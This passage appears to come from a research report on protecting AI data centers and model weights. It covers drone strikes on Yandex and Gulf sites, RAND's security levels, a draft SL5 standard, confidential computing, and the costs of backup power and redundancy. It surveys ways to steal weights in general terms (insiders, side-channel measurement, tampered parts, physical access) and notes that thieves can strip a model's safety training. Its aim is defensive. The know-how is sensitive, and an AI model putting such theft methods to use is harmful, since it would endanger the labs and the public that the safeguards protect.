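The outages affected people who may not have considered themselves Yandex customers. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists problems at news sites, a restaurant chain, a St. Petersburg airport, and blood sugar monitoring services for people with diabetes. In Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, people couldn't order taxis or food. Some users of Yandex's payment service could not access their money. Yandex said the funds were safe but could not say when everything would work again.

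Search, maps, taxis and email had started to return by October 12. On October 29, Yandex withdrew its financial forecast for the year and said it had restored "key features" but was still working on the rest, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Suspends 2026 Guidance After Data Centers Come Under Fire* (2026).

On November 10, Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of the customer data in its cloud. It could not restore the remaining 2.84 percent because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)). By early December, the company had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Yandex Disk, its file storage service (Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026)).

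Automatic copying probably explains much of the difference. Yandex kept copies of files uploaded to its cloud storage in several data centers, but customers who rented virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware) had to arrange their own backups. Yandex says those who used its backup service lost nothing, and it now turns backups on by default for new virtual machines, according to Anadolu's *Yandex, bulut hizmetindeki verilerin yüzde 97'sine erişimi yeniden sağladı*.

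The 2.84 percent is an average over all the company's data. A business whose only database was on a destroyed machine lost everything it had there.

### What happened to the AI supercomputers?

The Yandex sites also housed the company's three supercomputers, which it uses to train language models and for other work. Two were in Sasovo. For more than two weeks, Yandex didn't say whether they had survived.

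On October 26, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer locations. They were not yet back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an interest in reassuring investors, but it did not hide all the bad news, since two weeks later it admitted losing customer data.

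If the statement is accurate, Ukraine interrupted Yandex's AI training without destroying the machines used for it. The whole Sasovo site shut down on October 8, so its two supercomputers were probably out of use for at least 18 days. A power failure can have the same effect, but the owner can usually restart the machines where they are, whereas Yandex had to find new buildings with enough electricity and cooling.

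Losing the chips would have been much worse. The supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, a model from 2020, and Western sanctions make even these hard for Russian companies to buy. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian IT expert, told Reuters that importers have to use expensive, indirect routes and find a seller who isn't afraid of sanctions (KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*).

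These machines are small and old by frontier standards. Yandex's best ranks 101st on the Top 500 list of supercomputers. The company could move it in a few weeks, but nobody could that quickly move a campus of several hundred thousand chips that depends on its own substation and a large liquid cooling system.

### Doubtful claims about the strikes

After the Yandex strikes, some cybersecurity experts said Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 percent of its usual level. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said there was less hatred and provocation on social media because there were fewer bots. Others soon disputed this.

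A fall in automated traffic would be unsurprising when a large cloud company loses several data centers. Bots also do ordinary work such as indexing web pages and checking prices, so the 49 percent figure alone can't show that the strikes reduced propaganda.

It is also unclear how much the attacks had to do with AI. The Reuters report that KSL published describes them as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions, which fits the choice of sites. But Kyiv said it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Antoniuk adds that the Sasovo data center is inside a machine tool plant that Britain has sanctioned for its links to Russia's defense sector. The plant may have been the target of the first strike, but that can't explain the next two.

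Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its leading AI developers, reported no disruption from the strike on its site. This is also weak evidence that it protected its data centers better than Yandex did, as some Russian commentators concluded, because the site probably had few services to interrupt. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, describes the site as still under construction, and the supercomputer that Sberbank plans to put there isn't due to start work until 2027.

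### Violence by civilians

Civilians have also used violence over data centers, but the evidence is limited. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reported that someone had fired at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data center. It linked the shooting to growing tension over AI construction but did not report any charges, a confirmed motive or the cost of the damage.

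The shots hit a house, not a data center or a construction site. In the January attack in Berlin, the people who claimed responsibility called for sabotage of data centers but damaged the public grid. Neither attack tested a data center's own fences and guards, so the incidents don't show how well those defenses would work. Both attacks harmed people outside AI companies, whom a laboratory's security staff would not normally protect.

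Residents who speak against a data center at a planning hearing, sue its developer or march outside its gates are taking part in ordinary politics. Officials who counted these activities with attacks such as the Indianapolis shooting would produce totals as misleading as the grid statistics that combine sabotage with reports of suspicious activity.

Data center owners have become more worried. Salute, which provides security staff to data centers, told Bloomberg Government that it had seen "an incredible uptick" in inquiries, and cybersecurity professionals said the FBI was contacting owners more often. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats as their biggest security risk. This doesn't show that attacks by outsiders have become common, because the AFCOM figure also includes threats from employees, and many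 of Salute's inquiries came in the weeks after the Gulf strikes.

### How much of this applies to frontier clusters?

Martin argues that the strikes revealed a risk to AI development everywhere. Data centers are hard to defend because they are large, stay in one place and rely on interdependent systems. They also take a lot of money and labor to build, so they are hard to replace. These weaknesses apply at least as much to frontier clusters as to ordinary cloud sites.

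Size can also limit the damage. The strike at Kaluga disabled several modules, while the attacks on the other two Yandex sites halted all operations. A campus with many separate buildings might keep some of its chips running after a similar attack. The number would depend on how much power and cooling equipment the buildings share.

The strikes are better evidence of what an attack would do than of how likely one is. The Amazon and Yandex sites were within range of a country at war with their owner's government or its close ally. The largest American clusters are thousands of miles from either war. A company in Indiana or Texas has much more reason to plan for a storm, a fire or a single intruder than for a swarm of military drones.

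That could change in a larger war. Iran said it attacked Amazon because of the company's support for the US military, and Russia gave a similar reason for its strikes in Ukraine. An enemy could give the same reason for attacking any laboratory whose models help a military, even if the cluster it attacks does no military work.

Guards and fences are meant to stop intruders and would be of limited use against such an attack. Brian Levine, a former cybercrime prosecutor at the US Justice Department, told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by a fighter jet. Defending a site against aircraft and drones is mostly a government's job, and Russia's digital ministry was already discussing it with the military in October.

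The main lesson of the AWS and Yandex data losses for training clusters is that owners should keep at least one copy of their checkpoints far enough away that a single conflict can't destroy both the copy and the cluster.

But a checkpoint can't replace the computers. Amazon's customers could move to other regions because AWS had spare servers of the right kind there. A frontier laboratory would have much more trouble finding a free cluster of similar size. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity already is.

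The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples shows the scale of the problem. If it were offline for six months, as the Amazon sites were, the owner would lose about 432 million chip-hours:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 180 days = 432 million chip-hours

That is enough for two complete 90-day training runs and would cost $864 million at $2 per chip-hour, before paying for any repairs.

The delay's effect on competition between AI companies is harder to estimate. Martin expects the Yandex strikes to have little effect on the global race because Russia is so far behind. Estimates of the gap range from Sberbank's figure of up to nine months to a Kremlin-aligned university's three to five years, but by either estimate Yandex was not near the frontier. An attack that stopped one of the few clusters able to train the most advanced models could have a much larger effect, but its size can't be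 measured from anything that has happened so far.

Companies have also had few real opportunities to practice switching to another site during a disaster, Bloomberg Government reports. The US cybersecurity agency had planned to study how data center failures could spread to sectors such as health care, but a government shutdown had stopped that work by April 2026. The problems with glucose monitors in Russia suggest that this question should be answered before an attack.

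### Insurance and investment in the Gulf

The Iranian strikes came at a bad time for the UAE, which wants to become a world center for AI computing. In May 2025, its leaders presented plans for a complex that would use five gigawatts of electricity. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take about one gigawatt of the capacity.

Iran has explicitly threatened the planned Stargate UAE campus. By September 2026, OpenAI had still not signed a lease there, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. Reuters reported that month that the UAE was revising its AI data center plans after the attacks, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* says the country was considering putting data centers underground.

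The strikes are a good reason for the UAE to change its plans, but they may not be the only reason for the missing lease. A project this large can also stall over money, chips or construction schedules. OpenAI did not respond to the Journal's request for comment, so outsiders can't tell how much the war contributed.

In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. Microsoft, Oracle and Google also operate data centers in the region. Martin argues that neither they nor AWS can reasonably promise customers that the disruptions won't happen again, and that the Gulf will remain a risky location even after the war ends.

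The cost of insuring data centers in the Gulf has also risen, which Martin cites as a sign of the lasting risk. Ordinary property policies usually exclude damage from war, so owners have to buy separate coverage. A payout can cover a building and its chips, but it can't restore the only copy of a customer's data or shorten the wait for new equipment.

Amazon says it remains committed to its customers in both countries and is replacing damaged equipment in the UAE. Haranas reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, including $6 billion for a third data center campus in Louisiana. Amazon had begun expanding in Louisiana before the strikes, so these figures don't show that it moved money out of the Gulf.

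An AI lab choosing a site now has to weigh the danger of war against the time it would take to build somewhere safer. A company that turns down a gigawatt of power in the Gulf has to find it elsewhere, and in much of the United States a grid connection takes years.

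## What could someone with physical access do to the model weights?

Someone who can get close to the machines might copy the weights, observe the hardware to learn secrets such as encryption keys, or alter the equipment. Good commercial security makes all of this hard for criminals. It probably wouldn't stop a determined government, and stopping one would affect how companies build data centers, buy chips and choose staff.

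### Why the weights are exposed

A company can encrypt weights in storage or on a network, which makes a stolen copy useless without the key. But chips currently have to decrypt the weights to use them. Homomorphic encryption could in principle let chips compute with encrypted weights, but Anthropic says in a paper on confidential computing that the method is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed AI needs. The hardware therefore contains readable weights whenever a model is training or answering questions.

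Many people's jobs bring them near that hardware. Construction crews build the halls, suppliers deliver racks, guards patrol, and technicians replace broken parts. In the Meta run described earlier, hardware problems interrupted training on 16,000 chips about six times a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have nearly 40 interruptions a day, though many would not need a technician in the room.

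Most people with physical access work for the cloud company or its contractors, since labs usually rent their computers. Labs also spread their work over several suppliers, so the weights are only as safe as the least secure site that holds them. elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and uses several kinds of chips, each with a different security design.

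Someone who steals the weights gets the result of the training without paying for the chips, data and research behind it, according to a study of model weights by RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization. Running the model afterward is cheap. The thief can also remove the safety training, as Thiergart noted in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centers and weights.

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and possibly two, has leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and Mistral, which had both given copies to people outside the company. Neither leak required breaking into a data center, which shows that guarding the building doesn't protect copies held elsewhere.

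### Theft, covert observation and tampering

IAPS considers weights easier to defend than most secrets because nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. A model's design and training methods contain much less information, so an engineer can leave the building with them memorized. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats protecting these ideas as a separate problem with its own set of security levels.

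The large size of the weights mainly helps prevent theft over a network. A portable drive can hold terabytes, so a site also has to control what people bring in and take out.

An attacker could covertly measure the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off and how its power use varies as it works. These measurements may reveal secrets such as encryption keys. Security researchers call this a side-channel attack. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against it, but independent researchers have trouble checking because chipmakers don't publish their designs.

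IAPS is particularly concerned about attackers tampering with parts before the owner installs them. Equipment shortages are therefore a security problem as well as a reliability problem, because they have led some data center owners to buy used parts or turn to unproven suppliers. An altered part can also stay in place long after the person who altered it has left.

### RAND's five security levels

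RAND interviewed just over 30 experts to find out what protection these threats require, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, sorted into nine groups. Several groups cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords, and others cover bribery, extortion and compromised suppliers. The largest group, with seven entries, is unauthorized physical access, which ranges from getting past entry controls to an armed break-in or a military takeover. RAND says attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real systems of some kind.

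RAND also divided attackers into five classes and defined a security level for each. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guards, entry only for authorized people, a log of visitors |
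| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Guards or locks at all times, searches for intruders and unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | More guards and sensors, a detailed log of all access, no outside devices near the weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervision for everyone who enters, strict device inspections, a completely isolated network |

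An SL2 data center may have guards and a sign-in desk, but SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 is the first level that accounts for theft by the company's own employees.

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority they assume a government gives to stealing the weights. RAND estimates that leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires SL5. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

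The experts scored how feasible each of the 38 methods was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states. A company can therefore be very secure against criminals and still have no defense against some methods a government would use.

These scores are rough. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave very different answers about physical access, suppliers and recruited insiders, and only two of them specialized in insider threats. RAND suspects its estimates are too low, because governments rarely reveal attacks and some methods are probably still unknown.

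RAND also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect the weights if the intelligence service of the country where it operates wanted them. Along with the risk of war, this is a reason for caution about placing frontier models in data centers abroad.

### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

RAND offered its levels as a guide for security teams, not a formal standard. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers, and two groups have since examined the gap. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation argues that the extreme concentration of value at these sites attracts both states and sophisticated insiders. NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft in July 2026 that identifies the main threats to AI data centers and suggests some solutions.

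The most demanding proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from AI labs, government specialists and data center companies. The draft covers tampering and interruption as well as theft, and describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of anything public.

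The draft is mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model at that stage to be worth more for internal research than as a product, so they are willing to disconnect it from the internet entirely, which would be impossible for a public chatbot.

The draft's requirements for the building come from US rules for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with shielding that keeps electromagnetic signals in. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Openings for power, cooling and fire suppression must not weaken the barrier. People enter through a small space between two locked doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed.

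Within this protected network, the weights stay in even more isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. Only software that the company has tested and digitally signed can run there, and researchers can't write and run code interactively. Most experiments would take place outside the enclaves, where the rules are looser.

### A limit on how fast data can leave

The draft assumes that some defenses will fail without anyone noticing. It therefore requires hardware that limits how much data can leave an enclave each second. The time needed to copy the weights out is:

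time = size of the weights ÷ outgoing data rate

If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 kilobytes a second, copying them over the network would take more than six years.

The same limit restricts legitimate work. Ten kilobytes a second is roughly 1,700 English words, shared among all the model's users. A small research group might manage with that, but a product with millions of users could not. These numbers are only illustrative, because the draft doesn't set a limit, but they help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so much about the idea. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought it ineffective and severely disruptive to normal use.

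Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing outbound traffic by keeping data-heavy systems inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from answers before they leave. The method still depends on the weights being much larger than the output people need.

Each enclave must be at a single site, and the draft doesn't allow a direct network connection between two enclaves. Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several sites, which Microsoft says frontier training already requires.

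The losses at Amazon and Yandex showed that backups at a distant site are essential, and the rule would still allow them. If a courier took a checkpoint to a second enclave every day, losing the first site would set training back by about a day plus the time the last copy spent in transit. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a day is 2.4 million chip-hours, or about 1 percent of a 90-day run, so the isolation would not make backups impractical.

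### What encrypted computing protects

Confidential computing reduces the number of places where the weights are readable. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how the hardware closes off part of an AI chip's memory so that neither the computer's operating system nor the cloud company's administrators can read it. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only after its security components have checked that the environment is safe.

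Anthropic says this would let a laboratory run its model on another company's computers without trusting that company with the weights. It protects well against a dishonest administrator or a hacker who has taken over the host computer.

Research published in 2025 showed that the hardware protection for data in a chip's memory can fail when an attacker has physical access to the machine. Thiergart and colleagues add that chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats their commercial products are meant to resist. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on the ordinary processor beside them to keep their memory private.

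The draft therefore calls for chips that control access to their own memory, encrypt the data they send one another, and detect tampering. A chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that such chips will be available in time.

In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although it was not ready for full use. The later findings don't contradict this. Confidential computing reduces the number of administrators a lab has to trust, but the lab still needs guards, locks and inspections to protect the machines from anyone with physical access.

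### Who may enter the room

The draft sorts employees into five tiers by their access to the weights and the systems that protect them. Everyone completes a disclosure form modeled on the US government's security clearance form. For the top two tiers, the company also interviews the employee and references. It repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. Only the highest tier may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times.

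A private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can. It has to rely on records it can lawfully obtain, and some states restrict how employers monitor their staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. Two-person rules help because an attacker then has to recruit or deceive more than one employee.

RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company can't secure the weights unless it cuts that number to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A more restrictive software interface could resolve part of this disagreement, since many researchers need to use a model but don't need to copy it.

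Outside technicians would need an escort for every visit, which could make the site less reliable in an emergency. Dense racks can overheat within minutes of a cooling failure, too quickly for a contractor to wait at the door for a cleared employee. RAND's version of SL5 puts security well ahead of availability, even with this kind of risk to reliability. An SL5 site would need cleared repair staff on every shift, and automatic backup cooling would be even more important than at an ordinary site.

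### Why construction choices come years early

A continuous shielded wall is hard to build around a hall full of working machines, whereas a company can change its password rules in a day. Thiergart and colleagues left many ordinary controls out of their first draft to concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff programs that take years to prepare. IAPS agrees that security is simpler and cheaper to add during design than later, and that some features have to be there from the start.

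Adding security features to chips involves similar delays, because engineers have to include the features before the final design goes to the factory. A lab that asks for them once the chips are on sale is too late. Most labs buy their chips from other companies, so they depend on the manufacturer's plans.

The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. Companies are already designing and building many of the sites that will be in use by then. A lab that doesn't expect to need SL5 for years might therefore still have to reserve space now for shielding, separate entrances and isolated networks.

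Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how separate the power, cooling and fire suppression for each protected area should be. Shared systems are cheaper, but one failure can stop several areas, and outside technicians have to maintain the systems.

The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify that a site meets the rules. Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A security chief under pressure to open a site on schedule has a conflict of interest, so an outside inspector would be more convincing.

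### RAND's data center for finished models

RAND said in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Its 2026 report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposed an SL5 facility that RAND says companies can build today with proven technology.

The new proposal covers a much narrower task, inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. The facility would have strictly separated parts, some of them connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most important components behave as intended. RAND also wants each part to have as few features as possible, since an attacker might exploit any extra feature.

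These restrictions make the facility unsuitable for most AI work. A training cluster needs huge amounts of data, new code and frequent repairs, but this facility has limited outside connections, runs fixed software and admits few people. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

The claim that such a facility is possible today means only that the technology exists. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so building one could reveal problems that are hard to see on paper. The facility also couldn't protect weights before they arrive, so someone could steal or alter them at the training site.

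### What the laboratories have promised

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard and is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed it to protect the weights from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods.

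The standard does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, for example by developing new attacks or compromising an insider. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should show that the model would not make such attackers much more dangerous. This argument may have been reasonable for an early model, but it becomes harder to defend as models improve. The argument also covers only what a thief could do with the model, and a state might be more interested in tampering with it.

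For physical security, it matters whether "employees" includes the cloud company's technicians. An Anthropic employee has said informally that the standard should cover people at partner companies who can reach the machines but have no permission to use the weights. That reading is sensible, but the comment is weaker than a written commitment.

Anthropic last updated its overall policy in May 2026. The third version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had concluded that it might be unable to provide the strongest protection without help, partly because of RAND's 2024 finding about SL5.

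OpenAI's security chief, several Anthropic employees and a former Google DeepMind security chief contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues say that contributing doesn't mean endorsing the whole document. Their involvement suggests that security staff at leading labs take SL5 seriously, but it doesn't commit their employers to it.

### Where the laboratories stand

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs had nearly completed SL2 and were moving toward SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that others were well behind. Thiergart called this a personal estimate, since labs don't publish their levels.

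On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (summarized in Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3." Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and that the government should require it.

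Anthropic disputed the report's description of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This objection is fair, because outsiders can miss both defenses and weaknesses. But Anthropic's own August risk report supports the main conclusion. In it, the company says its security is not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and that sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods are "out of scope" for current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets this standard yet and that it was investing heavily to do so.

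The two estimates are 19 months apart and close to the same level. The labs may have made small improvements that neither estimate is precise enough to show. Criminals also have more reason to steal a 2026 model than a 2025 one, so a lab has to keep improving just to stay at SL3.

A single rating also can't show how well a company protects its buildings. RAND's scale combines physical and digital security, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in the other. A company might have excellent guards but poor control over its software, or the reverse. Physical security may also differ from site to site if a lab rents from several cloud companies.

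AI labs are preparing for more capable attackers by recruiting former intelligence staff, as *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes. RAND's SL4 requires people with experience of how intelligence agencies work, so these hires fill a gap. But they can't quickly change a building that another company designed and owns.

### Is SL5 possible, and could anyone work there?

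RAND's experts disagreed about whether SL5 is achievable. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states in a top-priority operation. Both groups would have reason to question spending heavily on SL5, the first because they think it's unnecessary and the second because they think it won't work.

A second objection is that SL5 would slow research so much that a company would fall behind. Thiergart accepted much of this in the 2025 talk, saying that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and that dividing information as strictly as the government does would be too burdensome. Few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center.

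Thiergart replies that labs should adapt the government's methods where possible and otherwise invent new ones. The 2026 draft shows what this might look like. It replaces government clearances with private screening and allows offices in cities such as San Francisco if they meet the same building rules. Researchers could also test most new ideas outside the enclaves.

This reply works better for some jobs than others. Engineers whose experiments don't need the main model's weights might notice little difference, but anyone who trains the model or studies its internal workings would have to wait for approval before running new code. That includes some safety researchers, whose work a laboratory should want to speed up.

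RAND's 2026 design partly answers the claim that SL5 is impossible, since running a fixed model in a closed facility is much simpler than training a new one. Thiergart and colleagues say securing training may require better chips, methods that don't yet exist for detecting malicious data, and government help. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further and argues that protecting frontier labs is a national security responsibility.

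The task force wants laboratories to make the preparations for SL5 that take a long time now, so that they can choose to work under it later. This weakens the objection about productivity, because shielding and better chips need not slow researchers until the company applies the strictest rules. The preparations would still cost money, and a laboratory might never use them.

Thiergart also argues that imperfect security is worthwhile if it makes an attack much more expensive. This is convincing for physical access, because even the most capable state can place only a limited number of people inside data centers and risks exposing them each time. If stealing the weights requires several recruited insiders and years of preparation, the state can attempt it at fewer sites, and the company has more chances to notice.

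## Which design choices reduce the exposure, and what do they cost?

The cheapest protection for a training run is a copy of its checkpoint at a distant site. Backup power and spare transformers cost more, but far less than the chips they serve. A second full-size site gives the best protection against losing the first, but it can cost more than $20 billion. Each of these measures creates a new dependence or risk, and some work against each other.

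| Measure | Harm it reduces | New dependence or risk | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second grid connection | Loss of one line or substation | Causes that affect both connections | Possibly years of waiting |
| Larger batteries | Outages of up to several hours | Battery fires | Nearly as much per kilowatt as a gas plant |
| On-site gas plant | Grid outages | A pipeline | Power costs about 5 to 80 percent more |
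| Spare transformer | A very long wait for a new one | The spare must fit the site | Typically millions of dollars |
| Barriers and drone detection | Intruders and small attacks | Guards and contractors with access | Small compared with the chips |
| Hardened or underground building | Blasts and drone strikes | Cooling equipment still outdoors | High, and hard to add later |
| Off-site checkpoint | Loss of the run's progress | Another place to guard | Very low |
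| Training over several sites | Loss of any one site | Network links and more copies of the weights | Fiber, permits and harder engineering |

### What a second grid connection is worth

Suppose a site's grid connection is down 0.1 percent of the time, or almost nine hours a year. A second connection fails just as often, but independently. Both are then down at once for a tiny part of the year:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or about 32 seconds a year

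If a shared cause, such as a storm, also disables both connections 0.01 percent of the time, the total rises to about 53 minutes a year, nearly all of it from the shared cause.

The second connection is still worth having because it removes about eight hours of outages. A third would save only another half a minute, whereas halving the time lost to the shared cause would save 26 minutes. Once a site has two connections, its owner should therefore look for anything that could disable both.

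A single fault can affect both of a data center's grid connections. The July 2024 fault in Northern Virginia affected data centers served by at least 25 substations, so the voltage on a second connection to a neighboring substation would probably have dipped too.

A second connection can also take years to get. Rabobank's *The sprint* puts the wait for a US grid connection at 36 to 84 months, while a data center takes 12 to 24 months to build.

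American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes a much more expensive form of redundancy, duplicating the whole system, including the AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that one large site with 636 megawatts of computing hardware cost $24.1 billion. A full duplicate would cost about that much again, and no company is likely to leave the extra hardware idle. Training can wait for repairs, so it usually makes more sense to duplicate the power and cooling but not the chips.

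### How far do batteries go?

S&P Global (2026) modeled the power supply of a hypothetical 627-megawatt data center that would open in 2028. A lithium-ion battery that lasts 10 hours would cost $2,103 per kilowatt, or about $1.3 billion for the whole site. An efficient gas plant would cost $2,293 per kilowatt, or about $1.4 billion. The battery would add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a site like the one Epoch AI examined, depending on whether it also had to run the cooling.

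A ten-hour battery would cover many outages caused by accidents, but not the blackouts in Berlin. Covering the 60-hour blackout would take six of these batteries and cost almost $8 billion. Diesel is far cheaper for rare outages that last days.

Batteries are more useful for short disturbances. They can carry servers through a voltage dip and smooth the power swings of training. They may also help a site connect to the grid sooner. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites a 2025 study which found that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers if they reduced their demand for about 22 hours a year. A large battery could keep a site's chips running for some of those hours. CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026) mentions a Google campus in Texas with on-site battery storage.

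Batteries can catch fire, as they did in Daejeon. Putting them in a separate building makes a fire less likely to reach the computers, but requires more land and cable.

### On-site gas is mainly a way to open sooner

In March 2026, data centers worldwide had about 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating and about 114 gigawatts planned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Companies will probably not build all of it. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* projects that the capacity of data centers with their own power will reach only 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

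On-site power is more expensive. Rabobank puts it at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 for grid alternatives. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so it would pay $44 million to $657 million more a year.

AI companies can afford this if it lets them open earlier. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimates that an AI data center brings in $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt each year. Even the highest extra cost is less than 7 percent of that. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* gives a similar range of 2 to 6 percent. Both firms sell analysis to the energy industry. Both also compare the extra cost with revenue, not profit, and it would be a larger share of profit.

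How soon a plant can start depends on the equipment. Rabobank gives 90 days for fuel cells and three to seven years for the largest gas turbines. According to Cleanview, one developer that couldn't get enough conventional turbines placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power equipment.

Running a site only on gas may get it power sooner, but the site then depends on its pipeline. Cleanview reports that New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have supplied one of OpenAI's Stargate projects. The plant also needs spare capacity, because turbines break down and need maintenance. At S&P Global's price, an extra 100 megawatts would cost about $229 million.

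The best protection is to have both a gas plant and a grid connection. Epoch AI says companies generally treat off-grid power as a stopgap until the grid connection is ready. An owner who keeps the gas plant afterward has two sources, though they may not be fully independent. During the December 2022 disturbance in Texas, grid faults also disconnected oil and gas facilities.

Solar power with batteries needs no pipeline, but it takes far more equipment. S&P Global calculates that its 627-megawatt data center would need 2,705 megawatts of solar panels. At $1,118 per kilowatt, the panels alone would cost about $3 billion.

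### Spare transformers

After a transformer fails, having a spare can cut the wait for a replacement from years to the weeks needed to move and install it. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples loses $4.8 million worth of computing each day it is idle, or about $1.75 billion a year. A large transformer typically costs millions of dollars, so a suitable spare could pay for itself within days of a failure.

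A spare can still sit unused for decades, but several sites could share one if their transformers have the same voltages and similar capacity. This is easier to arrange when a company orders the transformers together. The spare should be far enough from the working transformers that one fire can't destroy them all.

According to Bloomberg Government, some data center owners are building their own substations. This gives them control over spares and guards, but they have to find people who can maintain high-voltage equipment.

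### Fences, drone detection and underground buildings

Data centers already use fences, cameras, guards and biometric checkpoints, but some former officials and industry insiders told Bloomberg Government that the sites may need security closer to that of nuclear plants. American Security Project says that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at outdoor data center equipment, but it doesn't describe any damage.

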